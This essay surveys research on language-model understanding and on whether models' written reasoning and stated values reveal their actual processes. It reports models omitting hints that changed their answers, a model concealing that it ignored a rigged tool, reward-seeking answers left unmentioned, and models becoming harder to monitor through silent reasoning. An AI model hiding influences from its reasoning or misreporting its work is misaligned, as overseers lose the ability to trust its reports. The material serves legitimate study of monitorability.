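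As rollofthedice2 notes, separate brain networks do not imply that language and reasoning carry separate information. Fedorenko and colleagues themselves write that language "reflects" the sophistication of human thought, and it can only do so if it shares some structure with that thought.

Riley also argues that a person without language can still think and fall in love, whereas a language model without language is "literally nothing at all". If removing a model's language means removing everything it learned from text, the claim is true but uninformative, since a brain without neural activity can't do anything either. If it means removing the parts that handle grammar, the claim is false for the models that Han and colleagues studied, which could still do most reasoning tasks after losing their most important language neurons.

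### What text leaves out

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, reaches a similar conclusion, but his argument depends less on the brain than on the limits of text. *AI and the limits of language* (Browning and LeCun, 2022) points out that words are good at describing separate objects and how they relate, but poor at describing irregular shapes, motion or the movements needed to surf a wave. People can make do with so little information because they already know the world. For example, they can tell from the situation whether "the box was in the pen" refers to a playpen. Browning and LeCun conclude that a system trained only on language will "never approximate human intelligence".

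They granted that such a system would have a shallow understanding of almost everything. As examples of its limits, they wrote that a model could explain long division without being able to do it, and that its attention and memory covered roughly a paragraph. Neither is true of current models, but the general point doesn't depend on those examples. Someone can read every book about surfing and still be unable to stay on the board.

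LeCun repeated his criticism in an April 2026 lecture, described in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said that language models "fool us into thinking they are smart" but are helpless in the physical world because they lack a world model. He uses the term to mean a system that predicts what will happen next, given the current state of the world and an imagined action. His new company has raised over $1 billion to build such systems, so he has a financial interest in the argument.

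Researchers can test whether a language model can predict the results of an action. The models that Han and colleagues studied could predict that a rubber duck floats and an iron chain sinks. This ability is a small piece of a world model, and it falls far short of predicting how a real rubber duck will move in a bath.

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum makes a more cautious version of the argument in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026). He observes that infants and mice can model their surroundings and plan without language, and infers that intelligence grows from this ability. He would give a machine a system for modelling the world first and add language later. He calls learning from text "a bet worth pursuing" for anyone with a trillion dollars, and doesn't claim that it must fail.

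### What people learn from language

Researchers can investigate what language teaches by studying people who grew up with little of it. Between 90% and 95% of deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language. Where there are few services for deaf people, some of these children reach adulthood without learning any established language, spoken or signed. They communicate with their families through gestures they invented, called homesign.

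*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) tested four homesigners in Nicaragua, aged 26 to 35, using tasks that needed very little language. In one, a participant saw plates holding one, two and four cookies, picked the plate with four, and then learned that those four were fake. The participant earned money for correctly predicting which plate a newcomer who didn't know about the fake cookies would choose. The correct answer was the plate with four. In another test, a matchbox turned out to contain a key, and the participant had to predict that a newcomer would try to use the matchbox to light something.

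The researchers gave the same tests to two other groups. One was the first signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children began to create in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when a school in Managua brought them together. The other was hearing people who had spoken Spanish all their lives but had little schooling.

| Group | Average schooling | Passed the cookie test | Passed the matchbox test |
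|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0.5 years | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language | 10.5 years | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing Spanish speakers | 0.4 years | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners did well on a test that involved a photograph instead of a belief. The experimenter photographed a toy duck on a chair, then swapped the duck for a truck before the picture developed. All four homesigners knew the picture would show the duck. They could therefore keep track of a representation that no longer matched reality, and seem to have had trouble only when that representation was someone else's belief.

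Four people are too few to settle the matter, because even if half of all homesigners could pass the cookie test, all four would fail about one time in sixteen. A lack of schooling is unlikely to explain the result, because the Spanish speakers had no more schooling and half of them passed. But the other half failed, so knowing a language doesn't guarantee success. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern in 35 deaf children and young people in Peru. Nearly all of them passed the photograph test, but few understood false beliefs.

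A study that followed Nicaraguan signers for two years provides better evidence that language is the cause, because it compares people with their earlier selves. In the task, as Scientific American describes it, the signers looked at pictures of a boy who puts a toy under a bed and leaves, after which another boy moves it. They then chose the picture that showed where the first boy would look for the toy. *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009) reports that adults who had learned only an early form of the language used few signs for mental states, such as "know" and "think", and did not show an understanding of false beliefs. People whose language developed during the two years also got better at understanding false beliefs.

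Early exposure to language may affect the brain too. *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children* describes 12 deaf children whose first exposure to American Sign Language was delayed by up to seven years. A brain region that normally responds selectively to stories about people's thoughts was less selective in these children than in native signers of the same age.

Language might help by giving children a form of sentence for describing mistaken beliefs. "Miriam said that she baked the bread" can be true even if Miriam baked nothing, because it places a false statement inside a true one. It is hard to draw a picture that does the same. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (de Villiers and de Villiers, 2025) followed 258 children aged three to five over several months. By the end, understanding these sentences was the main direct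 predictor of success on false-belief tasks, although vocabulary and self-control also helped. The link is less clear in Cantonese, which hardly marks such sentences, so this kind of grammar may be one route among several.

*Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?* (2023) also questions whether failing the tasks shows a lasting deficit in understanding other people. The homesigners in Nicaragua got on well with family, friends and strangers, which would be surprising if they had little idea what other people were thinking.

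Even so, these results fit well with the finding that adults can lose most of their grammar and still understand false beliefs. People may need language to acquire an ability that they can later use without it. Riley overlooks this possibility.

But the deaf participants had bodies, families and years of experience before anyone tested them, so their results show that language can add to a human mind, not that text alone could produce one. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten make the stronger claim that a powerful enough learner can recover much of the structure of the human world from language. They point out that a vocabulary contains thousands of ideas that earlier generations had to work out. For example, hardly anyone could invent number words on their own, but children learn them easily. People without number words struggle to keep track of exact quantities.

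They say the most direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other kinds of data, such as images. They predict that the networks without language would do poorly at analogies and at understanding other minds. They acknowledge that language models are trained on far more language than any person encounters, so their success is weak evidence about how a child learns.

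### The octopus on the cable

*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, makes the best-known argument against learning meaning from text. In its thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict how each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them.

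The octopus can make small talk without being detected. Then the person on the other island is chased by a bear, grabs some sticks, and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller argue that it could not work out a useful answer. They define meaning as a link between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to convey. Since the octopus sees only the words, they conclude that it cannot learn the link.

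*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises the main replies. Piantadosi and Hill argue that much of a word's meaning comes from its role among other ideas. On this view, knowing what "bear" means is largely knowing that bears are animals, are dangerous and can outrun people, all of which a system can learn from text. Søgaard argues that a learner could probably work out even what words refer to, because the pattern of which words occur together is similar across languages and resembles patterns in images.

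People who were born blind provide some support for these replies. They learn what animals look like largely from language, and their knowledge mostly matches that of sighted people, though less closely for colour. But they have other senses, so they are not in the octopus's position.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most or all of the content words in passages with nonsense. A language model could often recover the meaning, turning "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". This shows how tightly the pattern of a text can constrain its meaning. But the model had already been trained on English, unlike the octopus, which had to start without any language.

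Merrill and colleagues showed mathematically that a learner can reproduce the meanings of a language from the statements people make in it if each expression has the same value wherever it appears. If the value can change with the context, the task may be impossible for any computer program. Human languages have many words whose value changes with context, such as "here" and "she". The result rules out a method guaranteed to work for every language with such words, but a learner could still do well on most of what people write.

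The octopus story can be read as a prediction that a system trained on text will be useless in an emergency. That prediction now looks wrong. The octopus had overheard only two people, while a language model has read countless accounts of bears, sticks and weapons and can combine them into sensible advice. The story can also be read as a definition of meaning. No test result could then refute it, because no score could show that the model has the required link to the world. But we also couldn't use it to predict what a model will be unable to do, which is what a nurse asking about two drugs needs to know.

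### What changed after 2024

Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had good formal competence but patchy functional competence. This was reasonable in 2024 but soon became harder to apply. Tenenbaum notes that OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, matched the top 0.1% of American high school students on a difficult mathematics contest but could not play tic-tac-toe successfully. A year later, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the same contest but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders.

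In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the three preprints because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt.

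Models can also complete much longer tasks than before. The evaluator METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that this length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. The tasks are mostly in software and have checkable answers.

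A model can't succeed at such tasks just by sounding right. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, and style doesn't affect the result of that check. So if reasoning means being able to solve new problems, a language model can learn to reason in mathematics and software.

But these models learned from more than predicting text, and much of their improvement came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts to fix a bug, and three of them pass the tests. Training makes the choices in those three attempts more likely and those in the other thirteen less likely. After many thousands of problems, the model gets better at whatever tends to lead to a right answer, such as checking its work or abandoning a bad approach.

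This differs from imitating text because the model can discover methods that nobody has written down and learns from whether its own attempts succeed. It also differs from training on people's preferences, because a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, adds that models trained this way can write more steps for harder problems.

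So the results of 2026 show that a system can learn to reason well from text combined with feedback on whether its answers are right. They don't show that predicting text is enough by itself. Much of the ability still seems to come from text, since further training works only if the model has already learned a great deal from it.

### Do models find the same problems hard?

If models solve problems somewhat as people do, problems that take people longer should also require more written reasoning from a model. De Varda and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing people's response times with the number of tokens the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering. Arthur reports that the two were correlated across seven kinds of reasoning task, both between problems within a task and between tasks. The researchers found the same in five other models.

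Arthur's own study, from September 2026, looked at abduction, or choosing the best explanation for something. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. People had to decide whether this was because Alec had jumped up in front of everyone or because his phone had rung during a performance. The phone is the better explanation. Arthur chose this kind of problem because its form doesn't show how hard it is. With syllogisms, by contrast, a model might learn that certain forms are hard and write more whenever it sees one.

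Each of 120 people answered 40 of the 160 items, and eight models answered all of them. Longer items take longer to read, so Arthur adjusted for length. After this adjustment, the correlations between people's times and the number of reasoning tokens the models used ranged from 0.20 to 0.55, which means the length of a model's reasoning accounts for 4% to about 30% of the variation in people's times. Averaging over many runs strengthened the correlation in all three models Arthur tried it on, although the increase for DeepSeek-R1 was too small to be statistically reliable.

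DeepSeek-V3, the only model in the study not trained specifically to reason, had the weakest correlation. But the difference between it and DeepSeek-R1 could have been due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that such training makes a model's effort more like a person's.

People also tended to do worse on the items that most models got wrong. They were right 85% of the time on items that at least three-quarters of the models got right, but only 49% of the time on items that at least three-quarters got wrong. Arthur takes this as evidence that the models were reasoning rather than recalling memorised answers. The pattern could also arise because some of the official answers are doubtful. If people do no better than guessing on an item, it may have no clear best explanation, and both people and models could "fail" it for that reason.

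Similar effort is also weak evidence of a similar method. Multiplying two long numbers takes more steps than multiplying two short ones, both for a child with a pencil and for a mechanical calculator. Arthur accepts this limit and presents the resemblance as a pattern to explain, not as proof that brains and models work alike.

### Where models still differ from people

"The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) tested whether models represent this difference the way the brain does. Thirty people read 108 sentences in a powerful scanner. For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the two patterns of activity were in the brain's language areas and in a model. If a model represents meaning as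 the brain does, pairs that are similar in the brain should also be similar in the model.

Eight transformers, the type of network behind current language models, matched the brain better than methods that ignore word order. They still matched it poorly, and did significantly worse than models designed to record how the words in a sentence relate to each other.

Language models may still be able to tell who chased whom. The comparison uses a model's overall pattern of activity, and a model might store the roles in a small part of that pattern, where they would have little effect on the total. It could then answer every question about the chase correctly even though its overall activity looked very unlike a brain's. The result is evidence against assuming that models understand sentences the way people do, but it is weaker evidence about how well they understand them.

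Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for differences in performance using 544 questions that are easy for people. They built these from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When these models had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question, the average fell to 86%.

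Some of that fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get the same question right five times in a row only about 86% of the time. A lower consistency score therefore doesn't prove that the model misunderstood the questions it sometimes got right. The lower score still matters in practice, because someone who relies on the model every day will see the occasional failures.

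Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. This is roughly where LeCun would expect models to be weak. But models still got most of the visual questions right, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that they are completely helpless.

### How to test for understanding

A person who can do one thing can usually do similar things, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that this assumption is unreliable for models. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since they can't take understanding for granted either. She cites a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out correct answers with its hoof,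 but was responding to small movements that its questioners made without realising. This was discovered by testing the horse with a questioner who didn't know the answer, and asking it more sums in the usual way would not have revealed it.

A fluent answer from a language model shows that it has good formal competence and has learned something about how people discuss the subject. On a familiar question, such an answer is only weak evidence of understanding, because the model may be repeating an explanation it has read many times. A nurse who asks whether a patient can take two drugs together could learn more by varying the question. The advice may need to change if the patient's kidneys are failing, but it should stay the same if only the patient's name is different. A pharmacist could then invent a case unlikely to appear in any textbook, work out the right answer independently, and ask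 the model about the case several times in different words.

A model that kept getting such cases right would understand the interaction in the sense that matters to the nurse, even if it had never seen a patient. If it failed when only the name changed, the nurse would have much less reason to trust its original answer, however well written.

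## Does the reasoning a model writes show how it reached its answer?

A pharmacist can use invented cases to test whether a model's advice about two drugs is reliable, but these tests don't show how the model arrives at the advice. Models now write out intermediate steps, often at great length, before they answer a hard question. A nurse asking about the two drugs might read in these steps that the first drug slows the breakdown of the second, that the level of the second drug in the blood will therefore rise, and that its dose should be lowered.

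The reasoning a model writes can serve two purposes. It can be working memory, where the model writes down a result it will need later, as a person does when multiplying 47 by 86 on paper. It can also be an account for a reader, like a doctor's explanation of a diagnosis made at a glance, where the diagnosis would have been the same without the explanation.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, makes a similar distinction. On a hard enough task, a model has to think out loud because it can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each token. On easier tasks, it may think out loud only because it tends to.

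### Changing the steps

Researchers can alter the written steps to test whether the answer depends on them. Suppose a model writes 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then adds the two to get 4,042. A researcher changes 282 to 292 and has the model continue from there. If it now answers 4,052, it was using the written figure. If it still answers 4,042, it either corrected the error or got the answer another way.

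In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes like this into a model's reasoning. They also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. These changes often altered its answers to algebra problems but rarely its answers to easy science questions, so the model relied on its written steps for the algebra but hardly at all for the science.

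If changing a step leaves the answer the same, it is hard to tell whether the step mattered, because long reasoning often repeats and checks its results, and a model can lose one copy of a figure and use another. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to allow for this by testing each step both with the earlier steps intact and with those steps disrupted. They scored each step's influence on the answer from 0 to 1. When the model Qwen-2.5 worked on problems from a difficult mathematics contest, an average of only 2.3% of its steps scored 0.7 or more. The model may still have needed many of the other steps, since small effects can add up, but a reader can't assume that a step mattered just because the model wrote it.

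### Planting a hint

To test whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer. One way is to plant a hint, much as psychologists secretly swapped photographs to test how people explain their choices.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint (about 2,060 tokens) than when it mentioned it (about 1,440), so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

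However, a model can use these hints without writing any reasoning, because a professor's opinion can sway it within a single pass through its layers. In 2025, METR repeated the experiment with hints that had to be worked out, and published the results as *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. Such a hint might say that the answer's position in the alphabet is the remainder when 4,042 is divided by 5, which is 2, so the answer is B. When the models needed written steps to use a hint, those steps nearly always showed them using it.

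Some inconsistencies appear without any planted hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini showed this kind of bias in 13% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed it in only 0.04% when it reasoned at length, although in tests with planted hints it had left out three-quarters of the hints that changed its answers. A single faithfulness score would hide the difference between its results on the two kinds of test.

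OpenAI has developed a broader set of tests, which it describes in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They measure whether someone reading the reasoning can detect three things:

- the effect of a change that researchers made to the question
- which of several possible methods the model used
- some property of the answer, such as whether it is harmful

Longer reasoning usually revealed more. The leading models did well on these tests, though not perfectly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* also reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective at detecting misbehaviour than looking only at actions and outputs. These results are consistent with the low rates at which models mentioned hints, because a text can leave out many influences on an answer and still contain more information than the answer alone.

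### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with the computation that produced its answer. They traced the computation in a simplified copy of the network, then checked their main findings by altering activity in the original.

The model used two routes at once. One estimated the total at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The estimate could be several units out, and the last digit would also fit 85 or 105, so the model needed both routes to reach 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

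When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5 and carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The method gives the right answer, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it.

Pretraining probably explains this. The training text contained many descriptions of how people add, so the model learned to write them. It contained no description of the model's own two routes, which developed because they helped it predict the right digits. Like the split-brain patient's reason for choosing the shovel, the model's explanation fits the result but did not come from the process that produced it.

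In this example the model gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation couldn't have contributed to it. If the model had written the 15 and the carried 1 before answering, it might have used them. Even then, it would have had to find 6 + 9 = 15 without writing smaller steps. Written reasoning always has such gaps, and in the J-space experiments one gap contained a whole step, the spider in the question about legs.

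### Reasoning in vectors

Some researchers want models to do more of their reasoning without words. Normally, a language model picks one token at each step and discards the probabilities it gave to the others. If it gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4, it might write "add", and the next step receives no direct record of how close the choice was.

A method called soft thinking keeps the whole set of probabilities. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers that represents it when it enters the network. Soft thinking averages these vectors according to their probabilities and feeds the average into the next step:

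soft input = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token and e₁ is its vector. In the example, the next input would be 0.6 times the vector for "add" plus 0.4 times the vector for "multiply". An approach called Coconut moves further from words by feeding the model's internal state back into the network without turning it into probabilities for tokens.

*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites the work of Fedorenko and others as an inspiration for research on models that reason in vectors instead of words. Their work suggests that much of human reasoning doesn't depend on language. Designers also hope that a vector can hold several lines of reasoning at once, whereas a written word commits the model to one.

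Wu and colleagues tested soft thinking on three models that had learned to reason in words. The table gives the models' average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Written reasoning | Soft thinking |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 72.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 80.1 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 79.2 |

Soft thinking did worse in all three, and the researchers looked inside QwQ-32B to find out why. The model's next prediction after a mixture was almost the same as after the most probable token alone, so it behaved much as if it had written down that token at each step. When they mixed two tokens in proportions of 0.6 and 0.4, signs of both lines of thought appeared in the first two or three layers, but the first token's line dominated in later layers. Adding some randomness to the mixtures raised the scores above those for written reasoning,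 so the poor results don't rule out the approach.

The brain evidence can't justify soft thinking. The cases of S.A. and G.S. show that a person can reason without much language, but they don't show that words hold back someone who has language. Whether vectors work better than words depends on how developers train the network.

Another technique, recurrent depth, runs some of a model's layers several times before the model writes the next token, so it does more computation per token. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) describes safety researchers' concern over reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses this technique. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company is committed to keeping its models' written reasoning interpretable. Researchers quoted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) judged that Astra does less of its reasoning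 in visible text.

OpenAI's own tests support this. According to its report on Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, the model's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. The tests don't show whether the cause is the design of the network, its training or both.

### Why silent reasoning is growing

Models may get better at silent reasoning even if nobody designs them for it. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models get better at solving problems without writing any steps as pretraining makes them better at predicting text.

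The usual measure of prediction is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave that token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were picking at random from eight options.

A plausible reason for the link is that people leave out steps when they write. A textbook may give an equation followed directly by its solution. To predict the solution, a model has to work through the missing steps within its layers. draganover (2026) gathers further evidence of the same correlation in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and argues that every leading developer should publish its own figures.

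Wang and colleagues also found that some changes to a network's design improve silent reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for how much a reader can learn from the text. A model that can reason silently may still write out the steps it uses, just as a person who can multiply 47 by 86 mentally may still use paper. But as models get better at silent reasoning, a reader can be less sure from a problem's difficulty alone that the model needed to write out the steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's own testing, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

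Training can also make a model's reasoning more revealing. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, and the reasoning became more so in all three. In other models, the training made it easier to predict unsafe answers from the reasoning.

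But reasoning can be informative about an answer without having produced it. You can tell from a lawyer's argument which verdict the lawyer wants, but the lawyer may have chosen that verdict before finding the argument. Bakker and Anwar also report that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer, which is better evidence that the model was using it.

### Translating internal activity into text

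If a model leaves things out of its reasoning, researchers can look for them in the lists of numbers that make up its internal activity. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which turn such a list into a few paragraphs of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how they work.

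The researchers start with three copies of a language model. They leave the first unchanged and record its activity as it reads text. They train the second, the verbalizer, to describe one list of numbers from that activity in words. They train the third, the reconstructor, to reproduce the list from the description alone. If the reconstructed list is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information in the original list.

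They score the result by comparing its error with that of a crude guess, the average list:

score = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of the average list)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. If the average list had an error of 10 and the reconstruction an error of 3, the score would be 0.7. The autoencoders in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions left out a substantial part of the activity.

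One of them helped to explain a misleading answer. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simple sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculator tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so someone who saw only its reply would have thought the number came from the tool. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before the tool returned its result and had then relied on that figure. A separate method, which traces how parts of the network affect the answer, supported this explanation.

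The descriptions can also be fluent but wrong. One description of a line of verse about a carrot quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Another description, of a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage didn't mention.

The training method makes such errors likely because it scores the verbalizer on how accurate the reconstruction is, not on whether the description is true. The verbalizer is itself a language model, and its early training consists of writing summaries, so it produces fluent prose from the start. A false detail may lower the score only slightly if it still helps the reconstructor. For instance, the name of a Korean source that isn't in the passage still indicates that the passage is about Korean history.

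Researchers can catch an invented quotation in a description by checking the text, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Both findings concern claims about the text, so they may not hold for claims about reasoning.

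As a stronger check, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but added a line of code to its instructions indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but almost always gave an even one when it was included. It never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's internal numbers, and applied that change. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A similar edit to the plan for a rhyme, from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

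These tools are better for suggesting what to investigate than for establishing the answer. In one exercise, an investigator had to discover a motivation that Anthropic had deliberately trained into a model. The investigator succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions, though that was up from less than 3% without them.

### When written reasoning is good evidence

When a model needs written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning is good evidence of how it got there. Researchers can test whether the model needed it by asking the same question without allowing written steps. If the model then fails, it probably relied at least partly on those steps. Researchers can also change a particular step, such as a figure for how quickly the kidneys clear a drug, and see whether the recommended dose changes to match. If it does, that is strong evidence that the model used the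 figure.

Written reasoning is much weaker evidence when the model can answer at once, when it explains itself only afterwards, or when it can use the influence in question, such as a professor's opinion, without working through any steps. It is weaker still as evidence about what it leaves out. If the reasoning mentions a hint, the model has almost certainly registered it. But models in the hint experiments often used hints without mentioning them, so the lack of a mention is a poor reason to conclude that a hint had no effect.

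The nurse can often use the steps without knowing whether they produced the answer. She can look up whether one drug slows the breakdown of the other and check whether the dose follows from that. If every step is correct, the advice has good support however the model found it. But she can't predict from the steps what the model will do with the next patient, because a different process may have produced the answer.

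## Does what a model says about its values predict how it acts?

When a model tells a nurse that patient safety comes before convenience, it implies that it would put safety first if it were placing the drug orders itself. Researchers can check this more easily for a model than for a patient like EVR, because they can repeat the same question and situation thousands of times. Since 2025, several groups have asked models about their traits or values and then given them tasks.

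### Questionnaires and choices

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models two standard questionnaires, one on personality and one on self-control. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology. In a test of risk-taking, for example, a model was told that good cards earned points and bad cards lost them, then decided how many of 32 cards to turn over. In another task, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion attached. The researchers recorded how often it changed its answer to agree with the user.

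The researchers used findings about people to predict how each trait should relate to each task. For instance, agreeable people tend to give way to others. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the largest models did better, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance.

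This test is demanding because a model's traits might predict its behaviour without following the human pattern. The researchers also compared repeated runs of the same model, and post-training had made the models' answers more uniform, so there was less variation that could predict behaviour. A second experiment avoids that problem by telling a model to be agreeable. This greatly raised its agreeableness score but had little or no consistent effect on how often it gave way to the user.

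Other researchers have asked models about their values and then offered them a choice of actions. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models whether they endorsed each of 56 values in 132 situations, such as health care in Nigeria. The models then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. For example, one action that expressed social power was deciding for the whole family which health care provider to visit. On the main measure, where 1 means perfect agreement between statement and choice, GPT-4o-mini scored highest at 0.56 and GPT-3.5-turbo lowest at 0.18.

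Those scores make the gap look larger than it was. GPT-4o-mini's statement and choice conflicted in only 15% of the 7,392 combinations of value and situation. The scores are F1 scores, which ignore one kind of agreement, apparently the common case here in which a model endorsed a value and chose the action that fitted it.

In *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), ten models chose among possible responses to 3,000 requests for advice posted on Reddit. Each response expressed one of ten values, such as security or achievement. The models also filled in a standard values questionnaire. The correlation between how highly they rated the ten values and how often they chose them averaged 0.32. It was 0.41 for 47 people who took both tests, so the link is also weak in people.

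The ten models made almost identical choices, which closely matched the average of the human choices. That suggests the choices depended largely on which response suited the situation, so they would reveal little about a model's own priorities.

In both studies, the "action" was another written answer. EVR did well on questions of this kind. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) calls such choices revealed preferences, economists' term for what people's decisions show about what they want. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) objects that a model faces no actual choice when it says it would divert an imaginary trolley.

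How well a model's stated values match its choices also depends on how the questions are asked. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that the match was much better when models could answer "no preference" to the questions about values, which removed the weak preferences. When models could also stay neutral in the concrete scenarios, many did so nearly every time, and the correlation fell to about zero or below. A single correlation from one questionnaire is therefore not enough to determine how large the gap between stated values and choices is.

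Having a model reason first does not seem to close the gap between its stated values and its behavior. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared stated values with the dialogue that models wrote for 4,941 scenarios, and found a mismatch that persisted when the models reasoned explicitly about their values. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue reduced the mismatch more than intervening in the reasoning did.

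### Does a model know how it will behave?

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict their own conduct, then measured it with nine existing tests of behaviour such as lying under pressure, breaking a company's policy and cheating on a task. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in each school subject when the user objects. A model with good self-knowledge should be able to predict in which subjects it does this most often. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly predicted that it would never do it in any subject.

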